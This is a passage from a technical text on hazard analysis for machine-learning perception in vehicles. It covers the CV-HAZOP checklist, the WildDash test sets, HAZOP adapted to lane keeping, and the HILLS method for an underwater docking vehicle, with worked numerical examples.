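Later publications give larger totals. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) gives 1,469 entries, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), the doctoral thesis of the list's main author, Zendel, gives 1,470. The list was always meant to grow, but that may not explain the whole difference. A 2017 journal article reprinted in the thesis still counts 947 meaningful entries but includes one numbered 1,350, so the larger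 totals may include combinations to which the experts gave no meaning.

### What public test sets leave out

To try out the checklist, the authors chose stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The program finds the same point in both, measures the shift d in pixels, and calculates

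distance = f × B ÷ d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With an invented f of 700 and B of half a metre, a shift of 10 pixels means a distance of 35 metres. If the program measures 8 pixels by mistake, it puts the object at about 44 metres.

Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged that 552 didn't apply to stereo vision, and they couldn't decide another 106 from existing images alone. That left 289 relevant entries, and the experts searched three public data sets for at least one example of each.

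| Data set | Image pairs | Listed conditions found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the conditions they found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture, or one object hiding another. All three sets of test images lacked many effects caused by the medium, by the sensor, and by several light sources acting together.

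These percentages depend heavily on how the analysts read the entries. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) admit in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that people could interpret the same generic entry in considerably different ways. They rewrote the list for stereo vision, described as exactly as possible what an image must show, and removed duplicates, which left 117 entries. They now counted an example only if the affected area was large enough to matter, for instance 1/64 of the image, and the data set gave the true distances there.

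At least two people then examined each of five data sets. They found 48 of the 117 conditions in at least one set and 50 in none. The remaining 19 were presumably those the authors set aside because the analysts disagreed, the area was too small or the true distances were missing. By this stricter count, KITTI contained only 14 conditions, or 12 per cent, even though the analysts now included a second, newer KITTI set. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the checklist and the counting rules.

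A data set's size was a poor guide to its coverage. The Freiburg set has more than 35,000 computer-generated images, and the analysts found 16 conditions in the part they examined. They found 14 in Middlebury, which has about 80 scenes.

The authors published 32 of the missing cases as suggestions for new data sets and divided them into border cases and negative cases. In a border case, the program should still produce a useful answer, such as when a lamp and its reflection lie along the same line that the program searches for matches. In a negative case, it should fail in a controlled way, for instance by marking part of the image as unusable. Examples include a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera, and two facing mirrors that reflect each other endlessly.

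A test set with one example of every entry would still miss combinations of entries. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests using coverage of every CV-HAZOP entry as a measure of completeness, but warns of a combinatorial explosion when testers sample systematically. The 289 entries for stereo vision form 289 × 288 ÷ 2 = 41,616 pairs, such as fog with glare, although many would be impossible or unimportant.

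### Do programs fail where the list predicts?

Finding a condition in an image doesn't show that it causes errors, so in 2015 the authors outlined the affected areas in the three data sets and ran six stereo programs on the images. A pixel counted as wrong if the program's answer for it was missing or off by more than two pixels. They compared the error rate inside the outlines with the rate over the whole image.

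In the 2017 journal version, all 18 combinations of program and data set had a higher error rate inside the outlines, by a factor of 1.07 to 2.31. As a control, the authors placed boxes of the same size at random positions in the same images. Error rates in these boxes were not statistically distinguishable from those of whole images, so the size of the outlined areas did not explain the difference.

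The difference between outlined areas and whole images was statistically significant for all six programs except the one that combined matches at several scales. KITTI was also a weak test because its true distances come from a laser scanner, and the reflections and dark materials that cause problems for cameras often cause problems for the laser too. Only 37 per cent of the pixels inside the outlines had a true distance.

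In 2017 Zendel and colleagues compared whole images instead of outlined areas. They sorted the images by the share of pixels that each program got wrong, from under 5 per cent to over half. Images with a listed condition were over-represented in the high-error groups for every program and every data set. In another test, on images from an animated film, 13 images with listed conditions separated good programs from bad ones about as well as 13 chosen at random. The selected images also gave a clue to why a program had failed.

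Both experiments support the claim that the listed conditions are difficult, but neither shows that engineers need the checklist to find them. No second group of vision experts marked difficult areas without it, and such a group might well have circled the same blank walls and bright reflections. The scoring also treats a wrong distance and a missing one alike, although they are very different for the warehouse truck, which can slow down when its camera returns no distance.

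### Test sets built from the checklist

The group next used the checklist to build its own test set, WildDash (2018), which checks whether a program can label every pixel of a road scene as, for example, road, car or person. The researchers searched dashcam videos on YouTube for difficult scenes from many countries. They reduced the list of visual hazards to ten categories, since it is often impossible to tell from a single frame whether blur, for instance, comes from movement or poor focus. For each image they recorded whether each category of hazard was absent, mild or severe.

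The first version had 70 public images and 156 whose correct labels the authors kept secret, so developers could not tune their programs to them. Fifteen of the 156 were negative cases, including an upside-down street, an aquarium and a close-up of a white wall. A program earned credit on an upside-down street either for a reasonable label or for marking the area as invalid.

The main score is the mean "intersection over union" across all labels. For each label, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that the program correctly gave that label, divided by the number that have the label in either the program's answer or the correct one. The table gives some results for one neural network, in per cent.

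| Condition | Absent | Mild | Severe | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Unusual road covering | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Rain, snow or fog in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The formula printed in the article for the last column doesn't reproduce these values. This one does:

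impact = 1 − (lower of mild and severe) ÷ (higher of absent and mild)

For overexposure, the impact is 1 − 17.0 ÷ 32.2 = 0.47. The impact cannot be negative, because the "mild" score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A condition that makes no difference will therefore tend to get a small positive impact by chance. On roads with an unusual covering, the network did best in the severe cases, yet the impact is 0.08. The large values for overexposure and underexposure are more convincing because the scores fall steadily as the condition gets worse.

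WildDash2, from 2022, has 5,032 scenes and adds a significance test for each condition. It also trained image classifiers to search raw video for difficult frames, which reduced the manual search by a factor of about ten for six of the ten groups.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), which sets out reliability requirements for vision components, used the original checklist to decide which artificial changes to existing images were relevant to safety. The researchers kept 954 of the 1,470 entries and dropped those that don't concern the image, including everything under "algorithm". Blur from poor focus counted as relevant, for example, because it matches an entry about the camera's focus. They tested only eight such changes.

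### From test images to training images

All these test sets are used to evaluate finished programs. One could object that a checklist for test images does not show whether the training data are adequate. A team could cover every entry with a test image even if its training set contained none of the listed conditions. The six programs in the 2015 experiment followed matching rules that people had written rather than learning from data.

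A team can look for the same gaps in training data as in test data. Zendel and colleagues state that their method also suits the composition of training data, and Zendel argues in the abstract of a talk that both kinds of data need quality control. Carter and colleagues propose the checklist as a model for analysing training, validation and test data in aviation. In the warehouse, a team that searched the training images for entry 0 would find no unlit aisles and could correct this before training the detector. To test the detector, the team would need separate pictures of unlit aisles, uncorrelated with the training images, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends. That paper also names the CV-HAZOP catalogue as a basis for judging test data.

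The WildDash experiments offer some evidence that the content of the training set matters. In 2018 the researchers trained the same kind of network on three image sets, including Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, and Mapillary Vistas, which has scenes from around the world.

| Training images | Score on Cityscapes | Score on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 2,975 images | 63.8 | 15.4 |
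| Mapillary, a similar number | 44.8 | 27.4 |
| Mapillary, 18,000 images | 46.3 | 29.8 |

Replacing the Cityscapes images with a similar number of more varied Mapillary images raised the WildDash score by 12 points. Using about six times as many Mapillary images added only another 2.4 points. A developer who tested only on Cityscapes would have chosen the network that did worst on WildDash. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the listed conditions, because the two training sets also differ in countries, cameras and types of street.

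The 2022 experiment comes closer to testing the checklist on training data. The authors took a network trained on Mapillary until it stopped improving, then trained it further on a mixture of 3,618 Mapillary images and 3,618 WildDash2 images. Its score for finding and outlining objects and areas rose from 37.6 to 42.2 per cent on the secret WildDash2 images. The score fell slightly on Mapillary's validation images, from 35.1 to 34.1 per cent.

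The extra images helped more with some conditions than with others. The loss of performance fell from 47 to 21 per cent on unusual road coverings and from 28 to 11 per cent in underexposed scenes, but only from 29 to 26 per cent with dirt, raindrops and reflections on the windscreen. A team that checked only whether the new training set contained dirty windscreens might have thought the problem was solved.

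This test still does not isolate the effect of the checklist. The new training images came from the same kind of dashcam video as the test images, so part of the gain may come from the network's familiarity with such footage. Training another copy of the network on an equal number of ordinary dashcam images without the listed conditions could have separated the two effects.

The reply therefore works well for finding conditions missing from the training data, but it doesn't show how many examples are enough. One picture of an unlit aisle lets a tester try the detector once, though even the checklist's developers say that useful statistics require more. Adding that picture to thousands of training images may teach the detector almost nothing. The team has to retrain the detector and measure again to find out how many examples are enough.

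The checklist can also miss a training inadequacy when no condition is missing from the data. The pictures that led a model to associate snow with bears contained plenty of both, so a count of conditions would have found no gap. To find the problem, someone would have had to count how often bears appeared without snow and how often other animals appeared with it. A count of conditions would also miss wrong labels.

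This limit comes from the generic model, which covers a vision system from the light source to the algorithm but has no separate locations for the training images, the annotators or the choice of what to optimise. A team could write "models are incomplete" under the algorithm, as one entry does, but to find out why they are incomplete, it would have to extend the generic model to include the process that produced the algorithm.

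## Automated lane keeping: a HAZOP of what the car perceives

An automated lane-keeping system steers, brakes and accelerates to hold a car in its lane. The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, and at Level 3 the driver may do something else until the system signals the driver to take over. If a Level 3 car misreads the road, the driver may not be watching to correct it.

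CV-HAZOP lists conditions that make an image hard to read, but a car maker also needs to know what the car will do after misreading one. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP to address that question. Molloy and McDermid work at the University of York, where Pumfrey had earlier adapted HAZOP for software.

### Functions before hardware

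Molloy and McDermid divide an automated vehicle's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing and understanding together produce a "world model", the car's record of where the lanes, vehicles and people are. The decision software cannot check this record against anything else, so it has to treat it as true. When the record differs from the real road enough to matter, they call the result a "hazardous internal system state", which can cause a hazard but is not itself one.

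They look for such states at the point where the decision software receives the world model. They locate that point in a lane-keeping system by dividing the system into five levels, from the product the driver buys down to the individual sensor.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Service | Automated lane keeping |
| Behavioural capability | Tracking objects ahead |
| Function | Locating an object |
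| Implementation | Detection by radar |
| Data source | Forward-looking radar unit |

The team applies guide words to the functions that feed each capability, without specifying the exact device or algorithm. One reason is that cameras are a mature technology and rarely fail completely. The available data suggest that more failures arise when software interprets the picture. The other reason is to make the analysis reusable. Aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. For example, the Airbus A380's steerable landing gear adds the hazard that the wheels could be pointing the wrong way at touchdown. Molloy and McDermid hope that car makers could share an analysis of lane centring or cruise control in the same way.

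The study still includes hardware faults as causes. A sensor can be dead, degraded or malfunctioning, and the software may fail to detect this. The study also covers cameras and radar separately because they fail in different ways.

The team considers the environment twice. At the start, it specifies the type of road and the weather in which the system is meant to work. Later, in the causes column, it lists "environmental factors" that obscure the road or degrade the image. That phrase covers fog, glare, mud and hundreds of other conditions, so a team would need something like a vision checklist to make it specific. The paper also suggests that the car monitor its own sensors. Rain and fog change the noise in the light scattered back to a laser scanner, and a car that detects the change could slow down or rely more on another sensor.

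### Guide words for a scene

Pumfrey's software method used a reduced set of guide words, on the implicit assumption that most data flows are simple values. A camera image is much richer, so Molloy and McDermid go back to the full HAZOP list. They drop "before" and "after" because they care about what is in the world model, not the order in which it got there. They add "intermittent" because real perception systems have lost and regained the same object.

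| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element | A pedestrian partly hidden by another goes undetected |
| More | Reports several things that are not there | An aircraft taxiing system picks up joins in the concrete as painted lines |
| Less | Misses several elements | The car finds too few lane markings |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | A Tesla shows a crossing truck where there is only cloud |
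| Part of | Misses an element that is there | Trees partly hide two pedestrians |
| Other than | Puts an element in the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | A pedestrian walking away seems to approach |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary | The car reacts when it has no need to |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for a safe response | The car recognises a pedestrian just before impact |
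| Intermittent | Finds, loses and finds an object, or keeps changing its class | An object switches between classes from image to image |

The paper acknowledges that several of these overlap and that experience might reduce them to false alarms and misses. It also notes that many deviations are harmless. For example, the truck seen in the clouds would disappear as the car drove on, but a car that slowed for the moon could be hit from behind.

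Engineers had applied HAZOP to lane centring before. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes a 2018 study for the US road safety agency that combined seven guide words, such as "loss of function" and "locked function", with 24 functions. The 168 combinations yielded 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins notes that such studies concentrate on malfunctioning components more than on the vehicle's behaviour, and that engineers have little guidance on how to interpret guide words for automated driving.

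### From a false lane marking to a test

The team first writes down a scenario. In the main example, the car uses a camera to stay in the centre of its lane on a motorway, another main road (an "A road") or a city street. The row below is slightly shortened from Molloy and McDermid's worksheet for this scenario.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Lane marking recognition |
| Guide word | Other than |
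| Deviation | The system takes other markings for lane markings |
| Hazard | The car follows a path that does not match its lane |
| Consequences | It may drive on the hard shoulder of a motorway, in a bus or cycle lane on an A road, or on the pavement in a city, and may collide with something |
| Causes | Wrong interpretation of camera data; camera values out of range; environmental factors; conflict between the camera and the car's stored data |

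A join in a concrete road could produce this deviation, much as one did in the taxiing system. If the join gradually diverges from the painted line, the car could follow the join towards the hard shoulder.

The method's last column is for derived safety requirements, which should make the causes less likely or limit the consequences. The published worksheets omit this column, though the authors discuss what could go in it. One of their suggestions is to meet a requirement with a different kind of sensor. They also list conflicts that the car could detect, such as a camera and a map that disagree about the road. For the concrete join, a team might write these two requirements, with invented numbers:

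- Design: if the camera's path and the map's path differ by more than half a metre for half a second, the car stops following the marking and asks the driver to take over.
- Test: on concrete roads with visible joins, by day, at night and in rain, the car stays within 0.3 metres of the lane's centre.

Physics provides another check. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of

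a = v² ÷ r

and the authors give a limit of 3 metres per second squared for normal operation. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the tightest permissible curve has a radius of 30² ÷ 3 = 300 metres. If a supposed lane marking bends with a radius of 150 metres, following it would double the permitted acceleration, so the car should doubt the marking or slow down. A join that drifts away gently would pass this check, and the car would still need the map.

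When the car perceives an object in the wrong place, the parameter is the distance to the vehicle ahead and the guide word is "more". The car overestimates the gap, so it follows too closely and brakes too late. Molloy and McDermid get this right for cruise control, but their detailed sheet for emergency braking wrongly lists the effect as early braking that merely frustrates the driver. Their summary sheet for emergency braking correctly lists late braking. A team that relied on the detailed row alone would have dismissed a dangerous deviation as a nuisance, so someone needs to check rows against each other.

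### Where the causes column stops

The lane-centring worksheets list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause of all 26 deviations. Because the entry applies to every row, developers cannot use it to work out what to fix. In terms of Burton's causal chain, the analysis traces the hazard back to the wrong output, and sometimes to a triggering condition such as an obscured marking. It describes the model's weakness only in general terms and does not identify the training inadequacy behind it.

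Elsewhere in the paper, Molloy and McDermid warn that models often generalise poorly beyond their training data and are overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. They suggest that a derived requirement might concern the choice of training data, the model's architecture or the loss function. Because image-recognition networks can misinterpret geometric illusions much as people do, they also recommend that the training data include many less structured places, with fewer straight lines and right angles. This recommendation comes from research on illusions, not from any row of the worksheets.

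To go further, the team would have to ask why the software misinterpreted the concrete join. The training images may have included hardly any concrete roads, or annotators may have labelled some joins as lane markings. The developers would need to inspect the data before deciding whether to add images or relabel existing ones.

The authors consider the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway, and reply that such failures still reach cars on the road. This shows that existing practice misses things, but not that this method would have caught them, especially since the authors drew on known failures when choosing the guide words. They had begun a trial on a small delivery robot in a university building, but the paper gives no results from it.

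### Which errors the rest of the vehicle can absorb

A HAZOP worksheet can record that the car misplaces a pedestrian without establishing how large the error must be to matter. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*. They studied the WATonoBus, a low-speed self-driving shuttle on the University of Waterloo campus in Canada that carries a person for emergencies. They argue that an ordinary HAZOP does not show clearly how an error in one module affects the next. A team may then underestimate the danger of an error that no later module corrects, or spend time on one that a later module would have compensated for.

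Their version of HAZOP follows each deviation downstream:

1. The analysts apply a guide word to one module, such as "less than intended" to perception.
2. They state the operating conditions and the objects concerned, for instance pedestrians at a crossing.
3. They express the deviation as a quantity of uncertainty that the module passes on. Here it is a larger error in the pedestrians' positions.
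4. They judge what the next module would do with that error in those conditions. Poor detection matters little in an empty area and a great deal in a crowd.

The team found 35 malfunctions, which could lead to five hazardous conditions of the whole vehicle. For example, the shuttle might be unable to switch to its fallback mode, or might react too slowly to its surroundings. The team then used these results in STPA, a method for finding unsafe control commands, and used the STPA output in simulated tests.

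For these tests, Sun and colleagues rebuilt three places on the shuttle's route. They gave the planning software a list of objects with errors added to their true states, so no camera or trained detector took part. At a T-junction, the number of possible arrangements of traffic is

(P + 1) × (1 + K)^S

where P is the maximum number of pedestrians, K the number of vehicle types and S the number of places where a vehicle might start. (This is a shorter form of the published formula.) Each starting place is either empty or holds one of the K types, which gives 1 + K options. With two pedestrians, three types and five places, there are 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 arrangements. The researchers then varied speeds, timings and perception errors, with about 100 tests for each arrangement.

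| Scene | Arrangements | Arrangements with a failure | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane at a crosswalk | 12 | 6 | 133 (11.08%) |
| Crossing a T-junction | 3,072 | 1,130 | 82,443 (26.84%) |
| Pulling over at a bus stop | 512 | 276 | 18,895 (36.90%) |

These percentages are not estimates of how often the shuttle would crash. The researchers discarded many easy cases, and a "failure" at the bus stop could simply mean that other vehicles had filled the space.

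The distance limits are more useful to the developers of a trained component. The planner met the required pass rate of about 99.7 per cent until the error in measured distance reached about 0.47 metres at the crosswalk and 0.41 metres at the T-junction. The researchers had planned to test errors of up to 1 metre, but they assumed that a planner that fails at one error level will also fail at every higher one. At the crosswalk, this let them skip the top 53 per cent of the range.

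A perception team could compare such a limit with its detector's performance in each data slice. If the detector places pedestrians to within 0.2 metres in clear weather but only to within 0.6 metres in snow, the team can use the T-junction limit to identify snow as the slice to investigate. Sun and colleagues do not take this step. They used artificial errors and leave realistic ones, based on real-world data, for later work. Their study therefore helps a team decide whether the vehicle can tolerate a wrong output, but does not show what in the training produced it.

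The tests also showed that the shuttle could get stuck in the middle of the junction when other vehicles were in two particular positions. The preceding analysis had missed this problem.

### One missed frame or thirty

How long an error lasts matters as well as its size, because a car sees the same object many times. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 80 metres ahead, and its camera takes ten pictures a second. To stop in time, the car needs a constant deceleration of v² ÷ 2d, where v is its speed and d is the distance left. The table ignores reaction time and assumes that the car keeps its speed until the first detection.

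| Frames missed in a row | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 78 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 20 | 40 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 30 | 20 m | 10.0 m/s² |

One missed frame makes almost no difference. After 30 missed frames, the car would have to brake harder than most cars can to avoid a collision. If its maximum deceleration is 8 metres per second squared, it hits the other vehicle at about 32 km/h.

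Thirty misses scattered among good detections would usually do less harm, since the software can keep a record of an object between sightings, but that depends on how the next module handles the record. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, the car's software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. Molloy and McDermid use the case to illustrate "intermittent" and also "late", because the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Counting the frames in which the car detected something would have hidden this failure, which came from changes in classification between frames.

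Engineers therefore have to translate a requirement on the vehicle carefully into a requirement on single frames. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for stop signs. The analysis starts from how many signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many detections the decision software needs and how far away the car must start to brake. As a result, the trained component must correctly detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. It must also place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

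At a steady 20 metres per second and ten frames a second, the car gets 40 frames of each sign. Two very different detectors could then score 95 per cent over a large test:

- One misses two scattered frames of every sign, and the car stops every time.
- The other sees 19 signs perfectly and misses all 40 frames of the twentieth, so the car drives through one stop sign in 20.

If misses were independent, a run of ten would have a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But misses caused by a gap in the training data, like those of the worker in the dim aisle, are not independent. A test should therefore report misses per sign and the longest run of misses, as well as the percentage of frames.

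Hawkins also requires the component to have a probability above 99 per cent of avoiding a false stop sign in each frame. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent error rate would still produce a false sign about every ten seconds, so the decision software must not brake for a sign detected in only one frame.

### What the standards ask about training

Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), developers instead identify insufficiencies in a system that works as built, find the conditions that trigger them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

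The same hazard can look quite different under the two standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In its example, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

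Under ISO 26262, the engineers rate severity, exposure (how likely the situation is) and controllability. Here they rate the injury as severe, exposure as low and the situation as "normally controllable", which puts the component in the lowest category, with no special safety requirements. The ISO 21448 assessment gives the same severity and controllability. Because both are above zero, the engineers must assess the remaining risk even though exposure is low. The authors then trace the causes of the collision, which include a latent learning problem. This cause is one step closer to training than those in the lane-centring worksheets.

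They also propose a requirement for the software that checks whether the car is inside its operating domain. The software must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If every output counts separately, the first limit is far looser than the second. The software has to produce at least five scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The requirement needs to state whether it counts single outputs or whole episodes.

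ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the analysis of training data. Its chapter on data includes the safety analysis of data sets, and a separate chapter covers the safety analysis of the whole AI system. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers should look for shortfalls in a data set at several stages of its life, propose countermeasures, and link every safety requirement for the AI system to the matching data requirements, in both directions. Abbaspour and colleagues list HAZOP among the methods for analysing the AI system. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn the desired safety properties of a data set into measurable requirements, and includes safety analyses of the risks that an insufficient data set creates.

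For the concrete join, the link would connect "the car stays in its lane" to "the component distinguishes joins from lane markings", and then to a required number of labelled images of concrete roads in each kind of light and weather. If the component later fails in the rain, the developers can follow the link back to the images taken in rain. If they cannot fix the failure, the standard requires them to report the limitation to the team responsible for the surrounding system. According to Hawkins, this duty applies whenever a component meets its requirements for only part of its input space. The vehicle's designers could then exclude rain from the operating domain or add another sensor.

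*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. It argues that existing standards do not provide that breakdown for Level 3 systems. A team can therefore document every link from requirement to image and still lack a sound basis for the target that the requirements start from, such as how many missed lane markings are acceptable in 1,000 miles.

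## An underwater vehicle: HAZOP at three levels, down to the training process

The lane-centring worksheets end at "incorrect interpretation of camera data" because they cover the car but not the process that produced its software. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* includes that process. Its method, HILLS, treats data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings as parts of the design, so a team can apply guide words to them as it would to a pump or a valve.

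Yi Qi and three colleagues at the University of Liverpool developed HILLS with Philippa Ryan Conmy of the London firm Adelard, and presented it at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022. Their example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a docking station. Its cameras send pictures to YOLO, a neural network that identifies and locates objects. The path planner uses these locations to choose a route. The full project also used a trained component to plan the vehicle's motion, but the paper covers only perception.

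### Eleven nodes on three levels

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

The system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP. Its nodes are working parts of the vehicle, with attributes such as "action", "data flow" and "data value".

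At the lifecycle level, most nodes are tasks that people carry out before the vehicle enters the water. Localisation is an exception, since the vehicle does it during a mission. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training, such as how much the model's values may change in one step.

At the level inside the model, the paper gives two ways to choose nodes. In a small network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, such as YOLO, the team groups layers into blocks and states each block's function, such as extracting features, so that there is an intent to compare deviations with.

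The team works from the top down, assuming that problems are easier to fix at higher levels. It can skip the level inside the model if it has found and dealt with every hazard at the other two.

### Guide words for data and models

Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary HAZOP guide words for the system level, with deviations such as "no action". For the two lower levels, they redefine three of these words and add five others. In the table, the examples for "part of", "wrong" and "perturbed" follow the paper, and the rest are invented.

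| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete | The developers clean only some of the data |
| Less | There is a smaller amount of data | Few pictures show the dock from below |
| More | There is a large amount of data | One dive supplies thousands of near-identical pictures |
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong | An annotator gives an object the wrong label |
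| Invalid | A value or flow is invalid and may conflict with another component | The camera and sonar record different times for the same moment |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete | A label names an object but omits its position |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | Someone plants doctored pictures in the training set |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | The water is too murky for anyone to name the object |

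The guide word "perturbed" extends the study to security. Qi and colleagues record deliberate attacks as "threats", separately from accidents. For doctored training data, they recommend a detector that checks where the data came from.

The guide word "less", which once meant too little liquid, now means too little data, so it is the most direct prompt for finding a gap in the training set. But it doesn't specify what kind of data to count. A team could have a million pictures and none of the dock from below, so it would need to combine "less" with a list of conditions like the one in CV-HAZOP. The worksheets printed in the paper are extracts, and none of their rows uses "less" or "more".

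Several guide words overlap. An unfinished label could be "part of" or "incomplete", and a mistaken one could be "wrong" or the traditional "other than". The printed worksheets also depart from the list, replacing "perturbed" with "attacked" and adding "imprecise". These problems are minor within one level, but they cause trouble when the team tries to connect the levels.

### Why a labelling fault is a latent hazard

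In HILLS, a latent hazard is a deviation found below the system level, where it poses only an indirect danger because no hardware is involved. A wrong label, for example, cannot move the vehicle by itself. In Burton's causal chain, it is a training inadequacy and not yet a hazard.

The paper is inconsistent about which item is the latent hazard. Under its written definition, the latent hazard is the deviation, "wrong label", but the worksheet lists "low prediction accuracy" as the latent hazard. The difference affects what a team does next, because developers can correct a label directly, whereas low accuracy could have many causes.

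### From a wrong label to an erratic course

Suppose some training pictures show only a corner of the docking cage, and annotators label that corner as a gas tank. The trained model then tends to misclassify the cage as a gas tank when the vehicle approaches at an angle. Near the dock, the path planner alternates between approaching a cage and avoiding a tank, and the vehicle swerves in the current.

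No single worksheet contains this whole chain, but it can be assembled from rows at each level. HILLS lists misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but the row that links the detector to the path planner comes from an earlier study in the same project, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

| Level | Worksheet entry | Mitigation |
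|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Wrong label, because a person made a mistake | Check the labels against what the pictures really show |
| Lifecycle | Low prediction accuracy | Keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X |
| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction gives wrong outputs | Use explanation tools to locate the layers responsible |
| System | The detector sends the path planner a wrong value | Add acoustic guidance as a second source |
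| System | Erratic course, unsafe distance from objects, collision | Keep the maximum safe distance if uncertain; plan the route in advance |

Of the mitigations, checking the labels would remove the cause. Acoustic guidance would not correct the model, but could bring the vehicle into the dock despite the wrong output. Keeping a safe distance "if uncertain" might not help, because a model that learned from consistently wrong labels can classify the cage as a tank with high confidence.

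Low accuracy may also go unnoticed. If the same annotators labelled the test pictures, they probably made the same mistake there, and the model's wrong answers will count as correct. The error will appear only if someone else labels the test pictures.

The row inside the model fits the chain least well. In the printed rows for that level, the causes of wrong outputs are design choices, such as too few layers, an unsuitable learning rate or a pooling layer that discards too much of the picture, and none involves labels. A well-designed network would also learn the wrong label, perhaps more accurately than a poor one. The level inside the model therefore adds little for this fault, and the causes listed there mostly trace back to the "hyperparameter setting" node one level up.

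### Linking levels by their guide words

A HILLS team fills in separate worksheets for each level and then has to connect them. Qi and colleagues propose starting with the guide words. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share the word "no", so the team considers whether one causes the other. The team can also connect two guide words if one includes the other, as "no" includes "part of", or if their meanings are similar.

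According to this rule, the higher-level deviation may be the main cause of the lower-level latent hazard. That fits a broken camera, which leaves the localisation software without input, but a labelling fault acts in the opposite direction, from the lifecycle up to the vehicle. The paper describes this direction elsewhere, when it traces vehicle hazards to low accuracy and low accuracy to bad labels.

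The rule works badly on the docking example if the team has only the printed HILLS worksheets. It links "wrong label" to the one system-level deviation with the same guide word, "wrong value", which in those worksheets leads to a loss of communication through a hardware breakdown or conflicting information. That link is implausible. The rule misses the link that matters, to the erratic course, because the worksheets list that under "no action" and "part of action", which have different guide words. It works with the row from Zhao and colleagues, who use "wrong value" for a misclassification.

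Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guide words is subjective, and that different experts may use different words for the same cause. Their approach works only in "the ideal case in which identical guide words are used", and they leave other cases to future work. Even identical guide words don't establish a cause, because "wrong setting", "wrong localisation" and "wrong extracting" all match "wrong value" as well as "wrong label" does.

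They also try to link the levels with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each connection. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the labelling was careless. Careless labelling gives a 50 per cent chance of low accuracy, and careful labelling 5 per cent. The total chance of low accuracy is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

If the developers then observe low accuracy, the chance of careless labelling rises from 20 per cent to 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71 per cent. A team could use such a result to decide what to inspect first.

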